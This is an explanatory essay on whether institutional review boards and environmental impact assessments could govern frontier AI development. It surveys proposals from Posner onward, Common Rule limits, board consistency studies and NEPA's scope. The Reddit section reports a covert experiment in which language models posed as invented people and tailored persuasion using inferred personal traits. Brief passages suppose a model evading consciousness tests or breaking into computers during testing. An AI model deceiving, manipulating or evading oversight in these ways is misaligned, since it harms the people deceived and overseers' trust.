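# Review boards and impact assessment as governance tools for AI development

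## What review boards and impact assessments are, and who first proposed them for AI

Governments and universities have long used two ways of checking a project before it starts. A review board is a committee that must approve the project. An impact assessment is a written study of the project's likely consequences that must be finished before the decision to go ahead. The best-known American review board is the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve covered research on human subjects before it starts. Many other countries call this body a research ethics committee. The best-known impact assessment comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), the first law to require environmental impact statements. Review boards and impact assessments are both kinds of prior review, in which someone other than the people who created a project examines it before it may begin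 or continue.

For about twenty years, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed applying review boards or impact assessments to artificial intelligence. The obvious place to apply them today is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Most of the proposals focus on capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, as distinct from research meant to make them safer. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

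The question matters in 2026 because companies now sell the kind of general-purpose models that the first proposals treated as a distant prospect, and governments have not settled who outside a company, if anyone, must examine the next model before training begins. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier emerging technologies, which regulators have handled with mixed results.

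### One project under a board and under an assessment

Suppose a company plans to train a new general-purpose model. It has reserved a data centre for four months, and its researchers expect the model to be much better than its last one at writing software and planning laboratory experiments.

If the company needs a review board's approval, it submits a plan. The members read it, question the researchers and vote. They may approve the plan, approve it on conditions (such as a halt for testing halfway through) or refuse it. The company may not start until they approve. This is approval regulation, a legal regime that prohibits an activity until an authority permits it.

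If the law requires an impact assessment instead, the company, or a public agency that has to make a decision about the project, must describe how the model is likely to affect people outside the company. It must also compare alternatives, such as a smaller model or a later start, and publish the results for comment. Once the consequences have been studied and disclosed, the company can go ahead, even if the study predicts serious harm. Lawyers call this a procedural duty because the law requires the study but doesn't dictate the decision.

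Review boards and impact assessments fail in different ways. Board members can approve a dangerous run because the company gave them too little information, or refuse a harmless one out of caution. An assessment can be thorough and accurate without changing what the company does. The tools are easy to combine because a board can require an assessment as part of the application, and much of the argument about using them for AI depends on which combination advocates have in mind.

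Whatever the mixture, a working scheme needs five parts, and proposals that omit one usually omit the hardest. It needs a *trigger*, the rule that decides which projects are reviewed; for the invented company, that might be the amount of computing it plans to use. It needs *evidence*, such as test results from the previous model, and *reviewers* who can understand that evidence and have no stake in the outcome. It needs a *decision* with a known legal effect, which could be anything from a published opinion to a prohibition. Finally, it needs *follow-up*, because nobody fully knows what a model can do until it exists, and the model may turn out quite different from the plan the reviewers approved a few months earlier.

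### From a federal board to a treaty

The idea of a review board for dangerous science in general, including AI, goes back at least to the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. According to the survey, Posner wanted a law that would send research projects in dangerous areas to a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board and forbid any project that the board found would create an undue risk to human survival.

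Posner had AI in mind, but not as the most pressing case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected his remarks in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*. He grouped AI with particle accelerators and nanotechnology as a possible source of scientific accidents, and wrote of this group that "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response". But he expected robots with human intelligence to be decades away, and *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of his book, points out that he left superintelligent machines out of his detailed analysis for that reason. His chapter on remedies, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, begins with the idea that the worst dangers are far enough off to leave time to prepare, and adds that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists".

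*Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, a hostile libertarian review from the Mises Institute, describes such a board as a federal agency that would perform a cost-benefit analysis of each project. Posner's own example of such an analysis is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people had asked whether its collisions could set off a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Without counting that risk, Posner estimated that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million. He then valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and gave it a probability of one in ten million per year, which makes an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years of operation, discounted at 3 percent, the expected loss is about $500 million, so the collider's total costs exceed its benefits by $100 million.

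Parson redid the calculation with a different upper bound on the probability, one in 500 million per year, from a team at the European laboratory CERN. The expected loss dropped to about $10 million, and the same collider passed comfortably. Parson concluded that people would settle such a case on their views about prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and would use the arithmetic, if at all, to justify the choice afterwards. He did not think this put science beyond public control, only that the proposed method was inadequate for deciding such cases. An AI board would have even less evidence to work with. The physicists could at least reason from the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic radiation, but a new kind of model has no comparable record.

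In 2012, eight years after Posner's proposal, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* called specifically for AI research review boards "comparable to those employed in the review of medical research proposals". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote the paper with Joshua Fox, then an associate of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

Yampolskiy and Fox argued from two precedents. The first was institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect the subjects of an experiment. The second was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) to protect everyone else. Its guidelines set standards for containing organisms in the laboratory and ruled out certain experiments, including the cloning of pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox worried mainly about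 third-party harm, the kind Asilomar addressed, which falls on people who are neither subjects of the research nor parties to it. They feared that a general AI able to improve itself could outcompete humans for the resources humans live on. They also argued that an AI modeled on the human mind might be able to feel pain, which would make it an experimental subject with a claim to the kind of protection IRBs provide.

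Yampolskiy and Fox described a board of AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced AI. The board would review each research proposal and decide whether it involved only narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, or might lead to full general intelligence. Narrow work could go ahead. For the rest, they listed measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to a partial or complete ban. They wanted to encourage safety research, as long as its risks were proportionate to its benefits.

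Yampolskiy and Fox's design consists mostly of a trigger for review and a list of decisions a board could make. They did not specify what evidence a research proposal should contain, who would appoint the experts or what would happen after approval. They also argued only briefly for their precedents, writing that IRBs had proven able to regulate experiments despite limited enforcement power, and that scientists had largely kept to the Asilomar rules despite the temptation to gain an edge by breaking them. They gave no figures for either claim. The trigger has since become the least workable part of the design. In 2012 a spellchecker and a general AI looked like separate research programmes, but a single frontier model now corrects spelling, sorts mail and writes software. A board that applied the 2012 test would put nearly every frontier project in the restricted class and would need another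 way to tell them apart.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such boards could also help AI safety research stay ahead of capability research, but they recognized that nobody reliably knows which work to hold back. One can argue that building AGI is dangerous until its designers know which designs are safe, but also that it should be built early, while the tools are primitive and progress will be gradual enough to watch.

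Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed the fullest of the early schemes in 2013. His paper *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a treaty covering nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. He based its test for when to regulate on the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may or must act against a grave hazard before science has settled how likely it is. An international body of experts would decide whether the available data showed "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level. If so, every state in the treaty would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until further research was done. The treaty could leave it to the technology's proponents to rebut the concern.

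Wilson recognized that research could not establish a probability for some risks. For these, he suggested that the experts identify steps that would prevent an extremely bad worst case, and that states take those steps if the cost was modest. His example was a failsafe mechanism in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons. A stricter alternative was to restrict the technology until its proponents could show that the risk, though still unknown, would fall short of a global catastrophe.

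Wilson would give the experts both tools. They could require permits and impose total bans, as a review board does, and order environmental, health and social impact statements. He wanted the group to include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, and to allow public comment before major decisions that were not urgent. States could override the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. Laboratories above a certain threshold of danger would register, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. The same rules would apply to publicly and privately funded work, because Wilson thought American biosecurity oversight had a gap. The government's advisers directed their recommendations on training to federally funded institutions while private laboratories multiplied.

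Sotala and Yampolskiy called Wilson's proposal possibly the most detailed one so far for regulating AGI, and it addresses each of the five headings. Its weakness is that regulation depends on an acceptable level of risk, which Wilson left for society to determine through the experts and the public forums that would advise them. Two panels with the same data could therefore reach opposite findings. Like Posner, Wilson treated AI as a future danger, and he considered only bioengineering, of his three technologies, an immediate threat.

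### Early objections

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had argued against the whole approach before Yampolskiy and Fox published. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) held that nobody could regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". He argued that computing power is central to military power, so a state that held back would give an advantage to states that continued. Even within one country, he thought, the authorities would struggle to stop individuals from doing the research. He wanted the US government to fund work on "friendly" AI, designed so as not to endanger people. He thought capable AI could also help governments spot the dangers of other fast-moving technologies in time.

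The argument that individuals can do AGI research on their own has weakened. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview of the debate by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, traces to McGinnis the claim that such research can happen in a garage. It contrasts this with the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's observation in 2015 that governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in the field, which gives regulators identifiable organisations to regulate. The most capable models now come from a small number of developers with very large data centres, consistent with the trend Scherer described. Rivalry between states does not depend on the number of developers, however, and a purely national board cannot address it.

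Kaj_Sotala and colleagues also report a 2015 proposal by Kaushal and Nolan for governments to fund AGI projects that met particular criteria. Kaushal and Nolan preferred this to regulation, which they feared would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it. Someone in the funding office would still have to judge whether projects met the criteria, which is much of what a review board does.

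In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and Joel Pitt denied that the only choices were "throttling AGI development" and plunging ahead recklessly, and favoured open-source development. They objected to using AGI as a trigger for oversight because there was no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and attempts to find criteria for one had failed. They argued that speculative long-term risks were unlikely to prompt regulation of something so hard to define, with such obvious economic value and uses in so many industries.

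This is a serious problem for the 2012 review board, whose main job was to sort narrow AI from general AI. It matters less for a scheme that doesn't depend on that distinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing resources, which inspectors could in principle measure without a theory of intelligence. Whether computing resources are a good proxy for danger is a fair question, but it is easier to answer than what counts as general.

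Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously favoured regulation. They thought an arms race among AGI developers would be one of the worst possible outcomes and noted that many technologies had come under international control, but admitted that the most effective approach remained unclear. Yampolskiy had co-written one of the proposals they surveyed, so he was not assessing them as an outsider. They also warned that developers who regard the rules as a nuisance and the fears as overblown will follow the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose.

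Their survey also cites Goertzel and Pitt, who suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of general AI plain to the public and policy makers. Full human-level AI might then follow quickly, while a treaty would take years to negotiate. The Existential Risk Observatory's more recent *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes an agreement under which states would pause AI once AI safety institutes determined that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Governments could negotiate such a treaty before an AGI Sputnik occurred, provided they could agree in advance on whose finding would trigger the pause.

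## How human-subjects review works and whether it could cover frontier AI

IRBs, which Yampolskiy and Fox took as a model for AI review, exist because scientists harmed the people they studied. The most notorious case is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors never told the men they had syphilis, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure.

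After newspapers exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. The act made board review a condition of federal funding for much research on people and created a commission to identify ethical principles for such research. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out three. Respect for persons means people decide for themselves whether to take part, with extra protection for those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and getting the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results.

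Federal agencies wrote these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until 2017, when the agencies revised it to deal with research on stored data and tissue samples. The revised version is in force.

### Who has to go to a board

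The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for clinical studies of the medical products it regulates, whoever funds the studies. Neither set of rules covers a company that trains a general-purpose model with its own money.

Many universities choose to send all their human research to a board, even when federal rules don't require it, and Maryland law extends those rules to privately funded studies. The federal government is not pushing for wider coverage. In its *February/March Newsletter* (2026), the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the boards, said it was revising the written assurance in which institutions promise to comply. One purpose was to clarify that the rules apply to research that the Department of Health and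 Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports.

If the government has authority over a project, the institution must next decide whether the project is research. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes journalism, oral history, and authorized intelligence and defense operations.

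The project must also have a human subject, who must be a living person. The investigator must either intervene or interact with that person to obtain information about them or samples from them, or use private information that identifies them. Changing someone's surroundings for the study counts as an intervention. Reading someone's records does not make them a subject if nobody could readily identify them from those records.

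### What happens to an application

Much research on human subjects is exempt from full review. The exemptions include most anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research, and studies that reuse publicly available information. They also cover "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand, such as having them play an online game. For some exemptions, a board member still checks that the researchers will protect privacy.

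Projects that pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk of everyday life or a routine medical examination, can go through expedited review if they fall into a category that HHS lists. The chair or an experienced member then reads the application alone and can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

A full board has at least five members. One must have mainly scientific concerns and another mainly nonscientific ones, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may answer questions but may not take part in the review. The board can bring in outside specialists, who do not vote. A majority of members must be present, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the research.

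Before approving a study, the members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that those risks are reasonable in light of the benefits. They also check that the researchers will select subjects fairly, obtain consent, protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor safety. They can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver will not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

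University officials cannot overrule the board's rejection of a project, though they can stop one it has approved. Once a project is approved, researchers must get the board's agreement before changing the plan, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, and it can suspend or end its approval. On paper, these rules are stronger than most of the AI proposals of the 2010s, which included little about oversight after approval.

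Human-subjects review may soon apply to fewer studies. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reported that HHS had given notice of a new rule to loosen the requirements, which it says no longer reflect how modern research works. butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, expect the rule to let more researchers bypass review boards altogether. Both pieces come from newsletters hostile to the plan, and HHS could still change the rule before it takes effect.

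### The exclusion of long-range effects

When a federally funded AI project does reach a board, the Common Rule excludes most of the dangers of frontier AI from the board's review. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board weighs risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. But another sentence tells the board not to count the "possible long-range effects" of using the study's findings among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

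There is a good reason for the exclusion. A study of memory might help advertisers sell people harmful products, and a study of race or sex and intelligence might influence legislation. If boards could reject studies because of how the findings might be used, they would become censors, deciding what the public should learn without having been given that authority. Responsibility is divided similarly in the Belmont Report, under which investigators and their institutions owe beneficence to the subjects of a particular project, while society at large must consider the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge.

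With frontier AI, though, people worry mostly about the long-range effects. Suppose a funded project finds a way to make models much better at planning laboratory work. Somebody may later use the method to make a weapon, or employers may use it to replace technicians. Both are effects of applying the knowledge, so the board is supposed to ignore them.

The exclusion doesn't cover every harm. If a model broke into other people's computers during a test, the damage would be immediate and wouldn't come from applying the findings. But the approval criteria cover only risks to subjects, and the owners of those computers are not subjects, so the board would have no ground for refusing the experiment in advance. It would hear about the break-in afterwards, because institutions must report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others".

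The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, took up this problem in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee thought most boards would read the sentence as barring them from considering even harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also pointed out that the rules let a board count benefits that go to everyone but not harms that fall on everyone.

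SACHRP thought many of these harms reach well beyond any one institution and would be better handled at the federal level. It did not propose that boards take them on, but recommended that HHS weigh benefits and risks to affected groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. Agencies could also amend the regulation to delete the sentence, without a new act of Congress. Boards could then consider misuse and job losses in the projects they already review, but the change would not extend their review to privately funded training runs.

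### A training run, a live experiment and a release

The hypothetical company from the previous section can train its model without a board's permission because it is spending its own money. If a federal grant paid for the training run instead, the run could well count as research, even if the company argued that it was building a product and not looking for generalizable knowledge. SACHRP accepted that kind of argument only for an algorithm that will never be used beyond its original dataset. It compared a tool meant for wider use to a new diagnostic test and thought the two should get the same degree of oversight.

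Human-subjects review of frontier AI would still require human subjects. Training data contains writing by and about millions of living people, but reusing publicly available information is exempt even when it identifies them. For studies of private data that fall outside the exemptions, SACHRP expected boards to find minimal risk, use expedited review and waive consent. The Congressional Research Service lists whether these protections are enough when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI as an open question for policymakers.

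The people paid to write and rate a model's answers are a harder case. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) describes an ongoing dispute over whether these workers are research participants. A checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics treats them as distinct from human subjects, while McKee favors including them, partly because some have to read disturbing material. If a board did review their work, it would ask about their consent and the risks of the work, but not about what the finished model could do.

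An experiment on chatbot users is much closer to the kind of research the Common Rule was written to cover. Say the company gives half its users a warmer version of the chatbot and measures how much they come to depend on it. The researchers are changing the subjects' environment and collecting information by interacting with them. A university team with a federal grant would need a review board's approval. The exemption for benign interventions would be hard to claim, since the intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect.

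Private companies can run some experiments on people without a review board's approval. In 2012, Facebook altered the mix of emotional posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether the users' own posts changed. Two of the three researchers who published the results in 2014 had ties to Cornell University. Cornell decided that its board did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers saw only the results. The journal's editors later expressed concern about the lack of consent, but noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

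Review seems patchy even among researchers who publish at academic conferences. McKee used a language model to analyze papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). About 9 percent of the papers had collected new data from people, and roughly a quarter of those reported independent ethical review (54 percent at NeurIPS and 10 percent at AAAI). Some researchers may have had approval and not mentioned it, so the figures may understate how much review took place. They would still be strikingly low in psychology, where reporting such review is standard practice.

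The rules fit public releases worst. The company is offering a product, and although it will learn a lot from people's conversations, generating knowledge isn't the release's purpose, at least in the legal sense. Some users might become subjects if the company studied their identifiable conversations. But someone who never uses the model could not become a subject, even if they lose a job to it or receive a convincing fraudulent message written with it, because no investigator is collecting information about them.

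### Whether a release is an experiment on the public

Some scholars think the law has drawn this line in the wrong place. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Linnet Taylor's article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes generative AI as an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Software companies used to test a product before releasing it. Now many keep it in permanent "beta" and watch users in real time, which in Taylor's view turns them into a laboratory population. Taylor's examples of the results include students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases.

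The comparison with academic research makes the argument much stronger. A psychologist at an American university who wants to study how ten students respond to a chatbot must normally go through ethics review, but a company can collect detailed personal conversations from more than 100 million people and use what it learns to build its next model with no outside ethics review. If the reason for review is that people deserve protection from those who study them, it seems odd for the duty to disappear as the number of people grows.

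*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen 2025) gives a reason to think that deploying a model is a way to learn about its abilities and effects. Laboratory benchmarks test for abilities somebody thought to look for, under conditions that may not resemble ordinary use, and they cannot measure social effects such as lost jobs. Forecasts are speculative. Large models are also opaque and may show abilities that smaller versions lacked. Developers therefore need to test models where people will use them, and they can't learn some of what they want to know any other way.

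But testing in ordinary settings makes the usual protections hard to apply. Mollen points out that people may not know they are part of a test, and those who do know may be unable to avoid it, for instance if the model is used in their workplace or a government office. Researchers also cannot compensate people if they cannot tell whom they have harmed. Starting small is supposed to let developers notice harm early and fix the design, but a language model is harder to fix than a simple appliance. An organisation that only pays for access to somebody else's model can do little more than stop using it.

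Mollen discusses deliberate real-world tests and explicitly sets aside the broader idea that introducing any new technology is a social experiment. Critics of that idea say it defines "experiment" so broadly that the word no longer distinguishes anything. Cars, contraceptives and television also changed society in ways nobody could predict, and their makers also learned from customers. If all those launches were experiments on human subjects, calling an AI release an experiment gives no particular reason to send it to a review board.

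One can answer this by narrowing the claim to companies that systematically collect data to learn how their models affect people. That narrower claim is convincing and supports reviewing a company's studies of its users. It gives less support to reviewing the release itself, because a company that kept no records would not be conducting an experiment but could still do just as much harm.

Consent is a bigger difficulty because human-subjects review assumes that a person can refuse and be left out. Someone who declines to use a chatbot still has to live in a society where other people use it. If a release threatened everyone, a strict consent rule would require billions of people to agree, and a single refusal would block it. Boards can waive consent when it is impracticable, but only if the risk is minimal, and whether a frontier model meets that condition is disputed.

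Anyone who takes the experiment argument seriously therefore has to give up either the release or the demand for individual consent. Giving up individual consent is more plausible. Societies already impose risks, such as those from power stations and new roads, on people who have not agreed to them, and rely on legislatures, regulators and public hearings to make that legitimate. Taylor goes some way toward this position in Issues in Science and Technology, calling for authorities to hold the experimenters accountable rather than leave safety to individuals. On that view, the Belmont Report still offers principles about fairness and harm, but its central safeguard, individual consent, doesn't work for a whole population.

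### The Reddit experiment

A research ethics committee examined a recent AI experiment on the public before it began, and the experiment went ahead in a form that most of the people affected found unacceptable. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds in real debates. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion.

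The researchers broke the forum's rules by not telling users that a machine had written the comments. The model wrote some comments as an invented person, such as a rape victim or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For part of the experiment, another model guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts to help tailor the replies.

The university later said that an ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They said the researchers had switched from general to personalised arguments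 without consulting the committee again.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially declined to block publication, telling the moderators that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review in future.

An American board with authority over the project could have refused it, and the researchers would have needed the board's agreement before changing the design. It is less clear whether the board would have refused. If it agreed with the university about the risks, it could have waived consent on the argument that people behave differently when they know they are debating a machine. Binding power would have prevented the researchers from ignoring advice, but it would not have corrected a judgment about risk that the forum's users would have rejected, had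 anyone asked them.

### AI systems as research subjects

A few proposals would have reviewers protect the AI itself, an idea Yampolskiy and Fox raised in 2012. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) see little reason to think present systems are conscious, but argue that developers could build conscious ones, perhaps by accident, and then make them suffer in large numbers. They want research organisations to commit publicly to moving in gradual steps, to assess systems for signs of consciousness at several stages under independent audit, and to consult outside experts before going further. They borrow partly from human research and partly from the "three Rs" of animal research, which are to replace animals where possible, reduce their number and refine procedures so that they hurt less. The animal rules may fit better because they don't require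 consent, which is hard to apply when nobody knows whether the subject can give it. A model with something to hide could also refuse the tests meant to expose it. Butlin and Lappas propose voluntary commitments, not a legal board, and they reject a moratorium on such research because the research could also teach people how to avoid causing suffering. A board set up to protect AI systems would have a reason to review a training run with no human participants, but learning whether the run might hurt the model would tell its members little about whether the model might hurt anyone else.

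### How well the boards do their present job

Researchers have measured the boards' consistency and speed fairly well, and the boards do poorly on both. The most useful studies follow one project through many boards. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) reports an attempt to get one observational study approved at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites gave it that. Another 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it by mistake, and one rejected it as too risky.

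Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 percent asked for any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Two sites insisted on provisions that the researchers believed made the study riskier for participants.

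This was one low-risk study within one health system, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The revised Common Rule now requires most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board, which removes much of the duplication but not the disagreement among boards. If 43 boards can reach four different answers about the same application, a single board's answer depends a good deal on which board is chosen.

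*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of inconsistency more generally and attributes it partly to a lack of institutional memory. Boards often have no searchable record of past decisions, so members cannot check how they or anyone else treated a similar case. The paper proposes training language models on a board's own decisions and policies to screen applications, with people still making the final judgment.

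In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether boards would notice a fraud. Its investigators invented a company and a gel for preventing scar tissue, which surgeons would supposedly pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent a plan for a human trial to three commercial boards. Two rejected it over safety. The third approved it and recorded that the gel was "probably very safe". That board had not checked the application's false claim that the FDA had already cleared the product.

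The investigators also registered a fake review board with HHS and advertised its services, and a real company asked it for a review. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often fraud succeeds, but the test shows that a board can give formal approval based on documents it never verified, and that a sponsor can keep applying until some board says yes. An AI board would be vulnerable to the same deception, because nearly everything it knew about an unreleased model would come from the developer.

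Reviews also cost money. *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers* (Sugarman et al., 2005) surveyed 63 centers and found a median running cost of about $750,000 a year. That figure excludes the value lost when research is delayed or never starts.

Nobody has measured well whether the boards protect people. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American boards. Most examined how the boards were organised, how they worked or how much they varied, and large gaps remained in what was known about their effectiveness. In 2023 the GAO recommended that HHS look for ways to measure effectiveness. It also found that OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, although the US had about 2,300 boards.

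It is difficult to measure how well review protects research subjects. Serious harm is rare, and a board that prevented a death would probably never know it. Nearly all covered research also goes through review, so there is no obvious group of unreviewed studies to compare it with.

### The critics and the defenders

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the system should be abolished. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argued that boards do more harm than good and that better management would not fix them because their design is at fault. Members with little training apply vague principles, largely in private, without precedents to guide their decisions or an appeals process to correct them. In his view, research seldom causes serious harm, while delaying and discouraging useful research can lead to many deaths.

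Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist at Baylor College of Medicine, wants reform instead. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), he blames much of the trouble on federal regulators, who began shutting down research at major institutions around 2000. One shutdown followed the 2001 death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Whitney thinks boards responded by protecting their institutions from regulators with paperwork that did little for participants.

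Critics often cite a study in which Michigan hospitals used a short checklist to prevent catheter infections in intensive care. Infections fell sharply in most units. In 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided that the project should have had fuller review, and data collection stopped until the office reversed its decision a few months later. The checklist consisted of steps such as handwashing, so it is hard to see whom the interruption protected.

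Defenders of the boards concede much of this. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 board chairs, members and administrators for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). He found that they disagreed over the meaning of basic terms and often didn't recognise how much their own views shaped decisions. He still concluded that research needs independent review, with more openness and better guidance. Porsdam Mann and colleagues attribute some of the delay to institutions that understaff the boards and to researchers who submit incomplete applications and answer questions late.

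The defenders' best argument is that scientists who know a board will read their plans may drop their worst ideas before writing them down, an effect that would never appear in a count of rejected applications. Scandals could therefore be rare because review works or, as Schneider believes, because the danger was always small. The evidence fits both explanations. *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (Lynch et al., 2019) supports ethical oversight but argues that its value should not be taken on faith, and calls for research into whether it protects participants.

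The data support the critics on cost and consistency, but their case for abolition also depends on the research not being very dangerous. That is plausible for surveys and hand-washing checklists. It is a much less safe assumption for frontier AI, where one project might harm many people who had no part in it, and even an expensive board could be worth having if it stopped one disaster. Inconsistent judgment would also be a more serious fault in AI review than in medicine, because a developer free to choose among several boards would need only one to approve.

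## How environmental impact assessment works and whether it could cover frontier AI

Environmental impact assessment requires officials to consider how a project such as a dam or pipeline will affect everyone around it, including people who have never heard of it. By contrast, an institutional review board (IRB) protects the subjects of a study and has to ignore the long-range effects of the study's findings. Most fears about frontier AI concern harm to third parties, so environmental review looks like a better starting point than human-subjects review.

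The American version began with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a sourcebook entry from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the original Senate bill would have set up a research programme and an advisory council. Witnesses at a 1969 hearing, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, also asked for an "action-forcing" mechanism, which became the environmental impact statement (EIS). Before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official has to write a detailed statement of the likely impact, any unavoidable harm, and the alternatives. The statement also has to weigh short-term uses of the environment against its long-term productivity and list any resources the project would commit irreversibly.

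NEPA imposes only a procedural duty, as the Supreme Court held in 1980 in *Strycker's Bay v. Karlen*. In a 1989 case about a ski resort, the Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law is meant to lead officials to choose less harmful actions by requiring them to describe the harm in public.

### Why a private training run falls outside NEPA

An agency must first decide whether it is about to take a major federal action. The term covers the government's own projects and its decisions to fund or permit other people's projects, as long as the government has substantial control and responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA. According to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026),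 a private project comes under NEPA if it needs federal or tribal land or an agency's approval.

The hypothetical company from the earlier sections is training a model with its own money, on chips in a private building, and no federal agency has to approve the run. Without a federal action, no official has a duty to write an environmental impact statement, however dangerous the model might be.

An agency could not close this gap by interpreting NEPA more broadly. Congress would have to give the government a decision to make, for instance by requiring a licence for the largest training runs. Issuing the licence would be a federal action, so an assessment could come first. But such a licence would already be a form of approval regulation, and the assessment would be an addition to it. Alternatively, a new law could require companies themselves to carry out assessments, as some laws on automated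 decision systems do.

A licence would not solve the whole problem, because NEPA is about the physical environment. In a 1983 Supreme Court case, residents near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor had partly melted down four years earlier, argued that restarting the plant's other reactor would damage their mental health by making them fear a second accident. The court held that regulators did not have to study this harm, because it would come from a perceived risk and not from a change in the physical environment. Job losses and fraud would be even further from NEPA's subject. A laboratory accident or an engineered epidemic would be physical enough, but the epidemic would also require someone else to misuse the model after it was trained.

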